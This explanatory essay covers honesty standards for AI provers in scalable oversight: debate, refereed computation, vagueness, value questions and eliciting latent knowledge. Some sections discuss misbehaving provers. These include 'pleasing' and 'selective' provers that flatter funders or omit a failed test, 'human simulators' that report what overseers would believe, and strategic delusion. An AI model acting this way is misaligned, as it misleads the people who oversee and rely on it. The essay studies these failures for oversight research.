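# Honest AI Provers on Questions Without a Checkable Answer

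## Provers, judges and honesty when answers can be checked

An AI prover is an AI system that answers a question and then argues for its answer to a judge who could not have worked it out alone. The judge, called a verifier in formal work, may be a person or a weaker AI model. It decides how far to accept the answer or, during training, how much to reward the prover. Research on this arrangement is part of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety that deals with supervising systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Researchers try to write rules under which a prover does best by telling the truth, so that the judge doesn't need to trust it.

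Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a language model that drafts laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Every passage has to be right, but having experts read a whole contract for each piece of training feedback would be too expensive. The judge will read a few sentences at most, so the rules have to ensure that checking those sentences is enough to judge the whole contract.

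An honest prover is fairly easy to define when somebody could in principle check the answer. This case also shows why the definition is much harder for forecasts, research judgements and questions of value.

### Two servers and one disputed step

The simplest example involves no argument in words at all. A client with a small computer wants the result of a long computation and pays two outside servers to run it, trusting neither. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed how the client can still be sure of the correct result as long as one server is honest. In outline:

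1. Both servers run the program and report an output. If the outputs match, the client accepts.
2. If the outputs differ, the two runs must have parted somewhere, since they began in the same state. The client asks each server for a short fingerprint of its machine's state at the halfway point.
3. If the fingerprints match, the runs parted in the second half. If they differ, the runs parted in the first half. The client halves the disputed stretch again, and keeps going until one step is left.
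4. The servers agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it. The client runs the single step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

A computation of a million steps takes about twenty halvings. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to the training of neural networks. The referee first finds the training step where the servers' results diverge, then the single operation within that step. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The alternative is a cryptographic proof that the server ran the program correctly, but producing one takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as running the program. The refereed method fails if every server is dishonest, because the client then accepts a wrong answer. If those servers disagree, the procedure still exposes the others as cheats,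 but it finds no proof against the one whose answer the client accepts.

In this setting, an honest server is one that ran the program as the client asked, regardless of its motives or anything it might "believe" about the output. Every run of the program gives the same output, so an honest server also has the right answer.

The guarantee requires honest servers to agree exactly, which takes some engineering even when they run the same program. Computers round off when they add decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different graphics chips do add in different orders. Two servers could therefore both run the program faithfully and still disagree, and the referee would wrongly rule that one had cheated. To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes all hardware perform the operations in the same order, which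 increased running time by about 60% on a small Llama model.

### Completeness and soundness

Theorists call such a set of rules a protocol, and they want it to have two properties, completeness and soundness. Suppose Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. Completeness means that if the claim is correct and Alice argues honestly, the claim succeeds whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is incorrect and Bob argues honestly, it fails whatever Alice does.

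Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the judge to accept a correct claim with probability at least c and an incorrect one with probability at most s, where c is above one half and s is below it. With two servers and a fixed program, c is 1 and s is 0, ignoring the remote chance of a forged fingerprint. If the protocol involves chance, values such as 3/5 for c and 2/5 for s are enough, because the judge can repeat the procedure many times and take the majority result.

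In these definitions, "honest" means only that a prover follows the behaviour the protocol prescribes for its role. That behaviour is called the honest strategy. Completeness and soundness together guarantee that the honest strategy wins for whichever prover has the correct side. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a strong version of this guarantee, in which each prover does best by following the honest strategy whatever its opponent does, on every question and not just on average.

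This can still work when the truth is very expensive to look up. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes a researcher who must choose between two AI models that predict how proteins interact. To test one prediction, a laboratory often has to make the proteins, purify them and image them with an electron microscope. The researcher has the help of two competing provers, at least one of which follows the protocol. In the basic version, the researcher can then pick a model nearly as accurate as the better of the two after looking up the truth at a single point, though the truth at that point must be available to look up. With one prover, comparable accuracy would require looking it up at almost every point.

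### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, applied the idea to questions in ordinary language. In the game it proposed, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system is trained to win as often as it can. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

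*AI safety via debate* gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. It follows only one line through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the whole tree.

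This is the two-server trick with arguments in place of machine states. Irving and colleagues show the link with a counting problem. Alice states how many primes lie below a very large number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for one of the halves must be false, and Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

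Irving and colleagues' argument depends on their central claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated the claim as something to test in each setting, and ran one small experiment themselves. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit it had to name in advance, the judge chose the true digit 88.9% of the time. This is an old result from a toy experiment. The experimenters knew which debater was honest because they had the image's label and assigned one debater to argue for it. The honest prover here is the one arguing for the correct answer, and this definition works because someone already knows that answer.

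### People as part of the program

Unlike checking a computer program, evaluating a contract or a literature review requires human judgement at some point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this judgement as an oracle, a theoretical device that answers any question in one step, with its workings left unspecified. Each query to the human-judgement oracle represents asking a person one small yes-or-no question. In the more realistic version, the answer is partly random because people differ. During training, the provers use what they already know to predict how a person would answer. Only the judge's questions go to real people, so the number of human answers the scheme needs is the number of questions the judge asks.

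They give the example of a researcher who wants to know from the published literature whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan: find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials of at least six weeks that measure final exam results, and run a specified statistical analysis. Most of these steps are mechanical, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so that question goes to the oracle. Suppose prover A leaves a study out and estimates a 75% probability that a person would call it flawed. If prover B objects, a group of human raters judges the study. A wins if about 75% of them call it flawed, and otherwise B wins.

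In this model, the correct answer is the one the plan would yield if someone carried out every step and put every judgement call to people. So the oracle restores the two-server picture of an agreed program with a definite output, except that people perform some of the steps. For the mathematics to work, the raters must answer stably enough for a prover to predict them, but they need not be right about the study.

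Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the fallible oracle among their open problems. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a later post from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, addresses part of it. The post assumes that people answer wrongly on at most a small fraction of questions, though nobody knows which ones. A reader asked how anyone could measure that fraction when many of the questions have no known right answer. The reply was that in some cases bigger teams with more expertise and more time give more accurate answers, which can be used as a standard for comparison. That is reasonable for questions where extra effort brings people closer to a fact, but where it only produces a more elaborate disagreement, the bigger team's answers can't serve as that standard.

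### Crisp and fuzzy questions

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same institute, follows a 2024 post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp question, such as whether a proof is valid, has clear criteria for a right answer, and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy question, such as what a research paper implies for its field, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

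A fuzzy task can be easy. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is fuzzy by this definition, since nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus, but people do it well and can supervise a machine that does it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise. Their historical example is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves to travel through. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, so asking more of them in 1880 would not have corrected the mistake. They gave it up only after the Michelson and Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

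If reviewers share a blind spot and reward whatever looks right to them, a prover trained on their approval will make its remaining errors where they are least likely to notice them. Breaking the question into smaller ones, as debate does, helps only if people judge the pieces better than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the pieces will be fuzzy too, such as how much one experiment should count towards a conclusion, while the protocols they review assume that a single person can give a clear and correct verdict on each piece. They also doubt that existing protocols can put correlated pieces of evidence back together.

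Li and colleagues motivate their work with an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many decisions with several plausible options, along with unwritten requirements, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Suppose two provers disagree about whether one modelling assumption was reasonable. Both have examined the data carefully, and each argues for the view it actually holds. There is no program that either prover failed to run, and no single step that the judge can re-run. If competent experts would disagree on the point, there may be no correct side. Defining the honest prover as the one arguing the correct side then identifies neither prover, or else whichever one the judge already agreed with. Completeness and soundness do not help, because both depend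 on whether the claim is correct, and nothing here settles that.

The holiday debate already had this problem. It made progress by finding a clear-cut question, whether the traveller's passport would arrive. But if the passport does arrive, the better holiday depends on what the traveller likes, and Irving and colleagues allow that a debater might fairly argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. They wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, but saw that debate becomes useless if that answer always wins. They also thought it easy to believe in debate for telling cats from dogs while doubting it for complex moral questions. The same year, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues raised as an open question whether the truth still has the advantage once statements are no longer easy to fact-check.

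The question has become pressing because AI systems now do much of this kind of work. Leike, now at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's Claude models came to write almost all of its research code during 2025, while a good part of a year's work on oversight brought little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. The work also includes forecasting. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to help write safety assessments, which come down to a probability that the next AI system is not covertly pursuing its own aims.

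## Uncertain, vague and contested questions

A question can lack a checkable answer because nobody knows the facts yet, because a word in it has no sharp boundary, or because people disagree about what matters. An honest prover has to do something different in each case. Take these examples:

- Will the European Central Bank cut its deposit rate before 1 July 2027?
- Is it promising to look for signs of lying in the internal activity of an AI model?
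- How much should the suffering of caged hens count against the convenience of cheap eggs?

The bank question is uncertain, the research question is mainly vague, and the hen question is mainly contested. Real questions are usually a mixture of these types. Whether the research is promising depends partly on what the experiments will find, and the hen question depends partly on how much hens suffer. The research example also matters in practice because Bowkis and colleagues list choosing research directions among the important tasks that people supervise badly.

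### Unknown facts

On 1 July 2027, anyone will be able to look up whether the bank has cut the rate. Until then, a prover can completely answer whether it will by giving a probability, such as 35%, though a judge may still want its reasons. The answer is honest if that number is the prover's credence, the probability it actually assigns to the claim.

A probability is still the right kind of answer to a factual question that nobody can ever settle. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, separates unverifiable factual questions, such as those about details of the inside of a black hole that nobody could ever find out, from questions with no fact behind them. The distinction has mattered in physics, where Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events happened at the same time in an absolute sense, but disagreed about whether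 there was a fact to verify. Whether an AI system covertly pursues its own aims may also be very hard to verify, but if the question is factual, a safety assessment can sensibly end in a probability.

A prover that puts its probability into words reintroduces some vagueness. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers containing various hedges and mark the lowest and highest confidence that the AI model seemed to have in each. The gap between the two averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi, and Japanese readers took the most confident phrases to be weaker than other readers did. There were only seven to ten readers per language, but the result is a good reason to ask for a number, although the models' stated numbers matched their accuracy even less well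 than their worded hedges did.

### Words without sharp boundaries

Suppose researchers have run every useful experiment on lie detection, and everyone agrees about the results and the remaining odds. Reviewers may still hesitate over whether to call the direction promising, even with all the information they need, because "promising" has no sharp boundary and this direction is a borderline case.

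A question can look borderline without being vague in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry gives the example of a boy whose mother can't tell by looking whether he is obese. She can weigh and measure him, which may settle the question. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible inquiry would settle it, and then the question itself is incomplete. Before calling a question vague, a prover should check whether more measurements could settle it.

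The sorites paradox makes vagueness hard to reason about. A one-day-old human is a child. If someone is a child on one day, they are still a child the next day. After 36,500 repetitions of that step, it follows that a hundred-year-old is a child. Under ordinary logic, anyone who rejects the step has to accept that childhood ends on a particular day. Philosophers have responded in several ways, which lead to different advice for an honest speaker.

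Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, accept that there is such a day but hold that nobody can know which it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Williamson's reasons, which are that the boundary depends on how very many speakers use the word, and that anyone who correctly judged a case just next to it would only be lucky. On this view, vagueness is a kind of uncertainty, so an honest speaker says "I don't know" and may add a probability. Field finds this "beyond belief", because it treats the question of whether a moderately rich man is rich like a question about the inside of a black hole.

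Supervaluationists consider all the ways of making a vague word exact that respect its clear cases. They count a claim as true if it holds on all of these sharpenings, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither. On this view, an honest speaker won't say that a man of borderline height is tall, or that he isn't, but will say that he is either tall or not tall. If a research direction counts as promising on every reasonable threshold, the prover can say without hedging that it is promising. But "there is a day on which childhood ends" also holds on every sharpening, so supervaluationists have to assert it and then add that they don't really mean there is such a day.

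Others treat truth as a matter of degree, from 0 to 1, so an honest speaker can call a borderline claim half true. Critics reply that this view mishandles hedged claims. If a man is on the border between tall and average, it is safer to say "he is tall or of average height" than to say either alone. But the usual rule makes an "or" claim only as true as its truer part, so the hedged claim is still only half true.

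Another approach places the difference in the speaker's belief. Stephen Schiffer holds that people have a special kind of partial belief about borderline cases. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, describes it as ambivalence, in which the speaker feels pulled both ways but doesn't think the truth lies on one side. An honest speaker would express that pull, perhaps with "yes and no". In Field's model, by contrast, your degrees of belief in a claim and in its denial can add up to less than 1. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that Sam is clearly rich, a 10% chance that he clearly isn't, and an 80% chance that he is borderline. Your degrees of belief that he is rich and that he isn't are then both 0.1, although you are certain that he is either rich or not.

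A prover doesn't have to choose between these theories to give a good answer. It should report the underlying facts that make the vague term hard to apply. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, imagines someone who can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full, answering a questioner who can't see it. "I don't know" is the right answer if the question is whether the glass is at least 65% full, but it is misleading if the question is whether the glass is pretty full, because the questioner will conclude that the speaker can't see it very well. "Sort of" and "around two-thirds full" are better answers. Dorr uses the example to argue that ignorance has nothing to do with our reluctance to answer borderline questions. Epistemicists disagree, but they too can say "around two-thirds full".

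This is also a reason not to make a judge answer yes or no. The mathematician Émile Borel wrote in 1907 that questions about what counts as a heap are "badly put" if they demand a yes or no, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Courts often have to answer such questions anyway, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this makes judges' decisions in borderline cases sensitive to irrelevant things, such as what they had for lunch. A judge who has to pick the winner of an AI debate over a borderline claim has the same problem, so training would reward the debaters for whatever happened to sway the judge.

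### Degree of truth is not probability

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) puts uncertain and vague answers on one scale. In its mathematical model of debate, answers are numbers from 0 to 1, which can stand for how likely a claim is or how true it is, and error is the distance from the truth. But the same answer can have a very different error depending on which of these it stands for. If the question is whether the bank will cut its rate, the truth will be 0 or 1, so an answer of 0.5 will be off by 0.5 whatever happens. If "this glass is pretty full" is true to degree 0.5, an answer of 0.5 has no error.

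The two kinds of number also combine differently. In the usual version of fuzzy logic, the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A, and "A and B" takes the lower of the two degrees. Suppose "this direction is promising" is true to degree 0.5. Then:

| Claim | Degree of truth | Probability, if the 0.5 is a probability |
|---|---|---|
| It is promising | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It is not promising | 0.5 | 0.5 |
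| It is promising and it is not promising | 0.5 | 0 |
| It is promising or it is not promising | 0.5 | 1 |

The contradiction gets 0.5 in one column and 0 in the other. The 0.5 is more reasonable than it looks, since people do say that a borderline tall man both is and isn't tall, though nobody would say anything like that about the bank's decision.

MacFarlane gives a similar example with coins. The chance that one fair coin lands heads and another lands tails is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Suppose instead that one coin is borderline shiny and the other is borderline old, and you half-believe each description. It doesn't seem irrational to also half-believe that the first is shiny and the second is old.

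However, the fuzzy rule has its own problems. In an example MacFarlane borrows from Rosanna Keefe, Tek is taller than Tim, and "tall" fits Tek to degree 0.5 and Tim to degree 0.4. The rule gives "Both are tall" 0.4, but it also gives 0.4 to "Tim is tall and Tek is not", which is absurd because Tim is shorter. Schiffer's special beliefs follow the same rule. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington proposed degrees of closeness to clear truth that behave like probabilities, and Decock and Douven (2017) argue that such degrees could come from how our concepts relate to one another. Her approach gives "Tim is tall and Tek is not" 0, so the arithmetic doesn't settle whether vagueness differs from uncertainty. Her degrees would still measure something different from probabilities, because more evidence should move a probability towards 0 or 1, but measuring a borderline glass more accurately doesn't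 make it less borderline.

*Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* (Dubois and Prade, 2001) traces long-running controversies over fuzzy logic in AI research to this confusion between degrees of belief and degrees of truth.

Nicholas Smith has proposed merging uncertainty and vagueness into a single number, the degree of truth that a person expects a claim to have. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (Keefe, 2016) illustrates the formula with a man, Don, who has one of two possible heights. There is an 80% chance that he has the first height, at which "Don is tall" is true to degree 0.5, and a 20% chance that he has the second, at which it is fully true. The merged number is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6. But it would also be 0.6 if there were a 60% chance that Don is clearly tall and a 40% chance that he clearly isn't.

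Those two situations are different for a research funder. If a direction is either clearly promising or clearly hopeless, a cheap pilot study could show which. If it is most likely borderline, the pilot may well leave the funder no closer to a decision. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision*, a reply to Smith, argues more generally that two rational people with the same preferences and the same merged number can make different decisions. Keefe's own objection is that Smith's formula gives everyone who knows a man's height the same degree of belief that he is tall, although some people apply the word more readily than others. Two honest provers could differ over "promising" in the same way, so a prover should state its probability separately from its judgement about what counts as promising.

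### Disagreement about values

People who argue about caged hens may disagree about facts, such as how much the hens suffer or how much a ban on cages would raise the price of eggs. A prover can give probabilities for those. But people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much a hen's suffering matters. If the argument would continue even if both sides accepted the same facts and used their words in the same way, it is about values. Whether a probability is useful then depends on whether claims about values can be true or false, which philosophers dispute.

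Moral realists think that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, and that a prover can have credences about them. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss how to act on such credences in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Suppose a ban on cages would deprive people of 10 units of convenience and spare hens 40 units of suffering. A prover has 70% credence that a hen's suffering counts a tenth as much as a person's, and 30% credence that it counts the same. With the low weight, the ban does 6 units more harm than good. With equal weight, it does 30 units more good than harm. The expected result is 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 6, a gain of 4.8 units, even though the prover thinks the ban is probably a mistake. "Probably not" would therefore be a poor answer to whether the government should ban cages. An honest answer gives the competing views, the credence in each,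 and how much good or harm the ban would do if each is correct. The calculation assumes that the views share a common scale, which isn't always true.

Other philosophers identify the right answer with what people would endorse on reflection. Roderick Firth's 1952 version imagines an observer who knows all the relevant non-moral facts and has no personal stake. The hen question then becomes a kind of forecast about a process of reflection that nobody will ever complete. An honest prover has to specify whose reflection it means and what they would learn, such as what life in a cage is like and how much a low-income family spends on eggs. It can then estimate what those people would conclude. If egg farmers and vegetarians would still disagree, the prover should report the disagreement and not average their views. Asking people what they think now is easier, but their answers could differ from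 what they would think on reflection.

Relativists hold that a value claim is true or false only relative to an outlook, so the honest answer is conditional. A quarter of 40 is 10, so with the numbers above, the ban is worthwhile to anyone who counts a hen's suffering at more than a quarter of a person's, but not to anyone who counts it at less. This answer is complete for a relativist, and another prover can check the arithmetic.

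Finally, there may be no fact to be right about. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral claims are all false because the facts they are meant to describe don't exist. Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes or plans and don't describe anything. Field compares some evaluative disputes to the question of whether chocolate or coffee ice cream is better. If that is the right comparison, a prover shouldn't say "50%", because this suggests a hidden fact that could go either way. It can report the facts, point out where somebody's views conflict, and present any preference it has as a preference. But this position can lead to disturbing conclusions. According to MacFarlane, Schiffer ends up holding that no moral claim is determinately true, and that it is indeterminate even whether torturing children for fun is permissible. Most judges would be alarmed if a prover expressed ambivalence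 about that, even sincerely.

The conditional answer is honest on all of these views, so a prover can give it without settling what morality is. A realist will still find it incomplete, because it doesn't say which weight is correct.

### Splitting the research question

The same method works on the question about lie detection. A prover can begin by defining an outcome, such as that by the end of 2028 an independent team will try a detector of this kind on a new model and find that it catches at least 90% of lies and raises a false alarm on at most 1% of honest answers. Suppose the prover's credence in this outcome is 25%.

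The next step is to set a threshold. If a funder calls a direction promising when it has at least a 20% chance of success, this one qualifies at 25%. But a sensible threshold depends on what the funder wants, because "promising" is relative to interests, much as "weed" is. The philosopher Delia Graff Fara pointed out that dandelions are weeds to someone who looks after a lawn and a crop to a farmer who sells them for food and wine. A funder who needs a working detector by 2028, and could back a rival method with a 40% chance at the same cost, should not call this direction promising. A funder with money for many projects, who would be happy if one in ten succeeded, should. A third funder may mostly want to learn whether the approach is a dead end. For that funder, the prover has to estimate how likely a failed project is to give a clear negative result, instead of relying on the 25% chance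 of success.

The full answer is therefore a probability for a defined outcome, a threshold, and a yes or no for each set of priorities. This is much easier to check than "yes, it's promising", but it doesn't quite answer the original question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a two-headed man who loses one head. Stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head" settles whether someone has decapitated him, but according to the encyclopedia, it changes the topic to one that merely sounds the same. An honest prover should state that the threshold is a stipulation and give the probability along with the yes or no. Without the probability, directions with chances of 19% and 21% look further apart than they are.

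A harder problem is that the outcome may not capture what the funder cared about. A detector could pass the test on today's models and fail on a later model that lies differently. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research has to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and probes of a model's internals, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does. Splitting the question moves the fuzzy judgement of how much a proxy shows into the choice of outcome, where a reader who sees only the 25% may miss it. A prover that chooses both the outcome and the threshold can also steer the verdict without stating a false probability. It would be safer for the funder to set both before hearing the prover's estimate.

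The defined outcome also leaves out useful results that nobody thought to list. A project might fail to build a detector and still discover a better way to measure honesty. Funders may have left "promising" open for that reason. Some supervaluationists argue that vagueness can be deliberate and useful, because it lets people fill in a meaning as they learn more. The philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson argues that in a borderline case, a judge is no better than anyone else at answering "Is this drunk driving?", but someone who knows what the legislators intended may be better at answering "Should this count as drunk driving?" A prover that knows what a funder is trying to achieve could likewise argue that an unexpected result should count as success, and the funder could judge that argument on its merits.

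## Five definitions of an honest answer

Suppose the funder of the lie-detection project has fixed the test for success in advance, and asks a prover how likely the project is to pass. The answer could be honest in at least five senses:

1. Truth: the answer is true.
2. Belief: it matches what the prover believes.
3. Calibration: its stated confidence is calibrated, so that claims the prover gives 70% come true about 70% of the time.
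4. Reflection: it is the answer the judge would reach after full reflection.
5. Impression: it leaves the judge with no false impression that the prover could foresee.

### Four provers and one question

Imagine that 100 earlier teams attempted something similar. Forty of them had promising pilot studies, and ten of those forty succeeded. The other sixty had weak pilots, and all of them failed. The new project has a promising pilot, so its chance of success is about 25%. Four provers know all this, and each answers the funder differently:

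- An overconfident prover reads too much into the pilot. It sincerely believes the chance is 90% and says so.
- A base-rate prover believes the chance is 25% but says 10%, because ten of the hundred earlier projects succeeded.
- A selective prover also believes 25% but gives no figure. It accurately describes three tests that the pilot detector passed and leaves out a fourth that it failed.
- A pleasing prover believes 25% too. It predicts that this funder, who is enthusiastic about the idea, will accept 60% most readily, so it says 60%.

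| Prover | Truth | Belief | Calibration | Reflection | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Unclear | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Base-rate | Unclear | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Selective | Passes | Passes | Nothing to test | Fails | Fails |
| Pleasing | Unclear | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If an honest answer is a true one, it is mostly unclear whether "60%" is honest, because the project will either succeed or fail and neither result makes "60%" true or false. Requiring a yes or no would fix that, but then whether the overconfident prover counted as honest would depend on whether the project happened to succeed.

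Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so the calibration column assumes each prover treats a long run of projects the same way. The base-rate prover passes because it gives all hundred projects a 10% chance of success and ten succeed. If it had given 25% to the forty with promising pilots and 0% to the rest, it would have been just as well calibrated and much more useful. So calibration alone can't distinguish a prover that shares what it knows from one that withholds it. Even the pleasing prover would pass if funders' guesses happened to be calibrated.

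All four fail the reflection definition, since a funder who knew everything and thought it through would arrive at 25%. But a prover that had never seen the pilot and said 10% in good faith would also fail, even though it was uninformed rather than dishonest.

Three provers fail the Impression definition because they can foresee that their answers will mislead the funder. For example, the funder will assume that the base-rate prover has no better estimate than 10%, and that the selective prover's pilot went well throughout. The overconfident prover passes because it can't foresee that its sincere estimate will mislead anyone.

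### Holding AI systems to the truth

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. The paper argues for holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, because an outsider can check a statement without knowing what the system believes.

Evans and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on honesty alone. A developer who wanted a system that could lie might make it so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. Responsibility can also be lost in a large network of AI systems, much as a company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat something that colleagues know to be false. And if training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this strategic delusion. If funders reward optimism,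 training could produce the overconfident prover described above, which would count as honest under both the belief and impression definitions.

Since nobody knows every truth, Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, made by a system that could feasibly have recognised this. The standard can cover forecasts, because assessors can compare a forecast with their own estimate. In Evans and colleagues' example, an AI system predicts a particular day's weather next year, and the assessors look at the base rate, which is what the weather is usually like in that area. Assessors who worked this way on the lie-detection project would approve of the 10% answer and might object to an honest 25%. Evans and colleagues accept that assessors should generally understand a topic at least as well as the systems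 they assess, but a judge needs a prover because the judge understands the topic less well than the prover does.

On some questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, assessors can't even agree on a probability. One proposal for these questions is to penalise overconfident claims and allow any claim that is cautious enough. Giving a probability isn't necessarily cautious. Someone who says that, having considered all the evidence, God is exactly 72% likely to exist is expressing great confidence in that number. By contrast, an AI system would be allowed to say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost everyone disagrees, including almost every scientist.

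This tolerance has a good purpose: to keep assessors from enforcing a mistaken consensus. But on fuzzy questions, the standard then restricts little beyond the tone of the answer, so a prover could argue for any research direction as long as it sounded unsure.

Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to be calibrated and not to mislead people with true statements. They call this broad truthfulness, and think it is too vague to enforce at first. Follow-up questions could achieve some of it. A user can ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind, or whether the system has told them everything it knows about the topic. The selective prover would then have to mention the failed test, refuse to answer or tell an outright lie. This depends on the funder thinking to ask and on someone being able to catch the lie, and Evans and colleagues admit that an AI system's statements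 about itself are hard to check.

### Asking for the better answer

Truth is also an awkward standard when a question is badly formed. "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false, since France has no king. An OpenAI team that tested debate with human debaters in 2019 used this example to explain why it changed the rules so that judges would decide which of two answers was better, without having to decide whether either was true. This suits vague questions, because a judge can prefer "around two-thirds full" to "pretty full" without deciding exactly how full "pretty full" is.

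However, "better" also needs a standard. The OpenAI team used physics puzzles with known answers, and found some unsuitable when they noticed a reasonable case for a different answer. Their judges could therefore be right or wrong about which answer was better. On a fuzzy question, "better" might just mean whatever the judge prefers at the time, in which case the prover that best pleases the judge wins.

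An honest answer could instead be the one the judge would prefer after full reflection, which is a natural standard for a question of value. But the prover can only predict that verdict, and the prediction may differ from its own view. Suppose a prover thinks a ban on caged hens is justified but expects that the judge, after years of thought, would still oppose it. The prover can honestly say that the judge would probably end up opposing the ban, but not that the ban is unjustified.

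### Reporting what the prover knows

Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. The central worry in work on this problem is that a prover will answer by predicting what the judge would conclude. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that the picture still shows it in place. The AI system can tell that the diamond is gone. A "direct translator" would report this, while a "human simulator" would predict what a person looking at the screen would conclude and report that the diamond is safe.

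ARC's *ELK prize results* points out that the picture is the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen, so a human simulator gives the same answers in both cases. An honest system and a human simulator both get full marks in training if people can correctly answer all the training questions. In a comic example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, someone asks a human simulator for an important superintelligent insight and is delighted to be told that their outgroup is to blame for every problem.

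Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two results about when training produces a simulator. First, if the people or programs that assess answers make mistakes during training, and a model can learn to predict those mistakes, then every model that masters the training task will be a simulator, because a model that reported its own beliefs would lose marks whenever the assessors were wrong. Second, even if the assessors make no mistakes in training but would make some later, a training method that cannot choose between equally capable models may still produce a simulator.

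One example is a model that learns to say whether computer code is correct. In training, a human engineer labels every example correctly. The model might learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and a method that could inspect a model's beliefs might avoid it. But the theorem does imply that a perfect record on questions people can check is weak evidence of honesty on questions they can't. Forecasts are a partial exception, because outcomes eventually reveal a pleasing prover if its judge is often wrong. Questions of value have no comparable outcomes.

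Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that the model considers most probable, whether or not it is true. They give the example of a football referee whose assistants are right about offside 99% of the time. If the referee follows them when they are wrong, the decision is honest but wrong. Another referee wrongly believes that the assistants have taken bribes and overrules a correct signal. That decision is also honest, just as the overconfident prover's answer is.

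A model's honest answer is also the true one if the model is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer. A forecaster rarely has that much information, so an honest forecast may differ from the true one.

Reporting only a best guess also hides how confident the prover is. It would answer "no" whether it gave the project a 25% chance or a 1% chance, and a funder willing to back long shots would want to know which. Friedl and colleagues recognise this and say their definition would have to change for a judge who wanted the model's credence.

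### The argument for stating a credence

The argument that an honest prover should state its credence has three premises:

1. An answer is dishonest if it presents something as the prover's view that isn't the prover's view.
2. On an uncertain question, the prover's view is a credence.
3. An answer that suggests a different level of confidence presents a different view.

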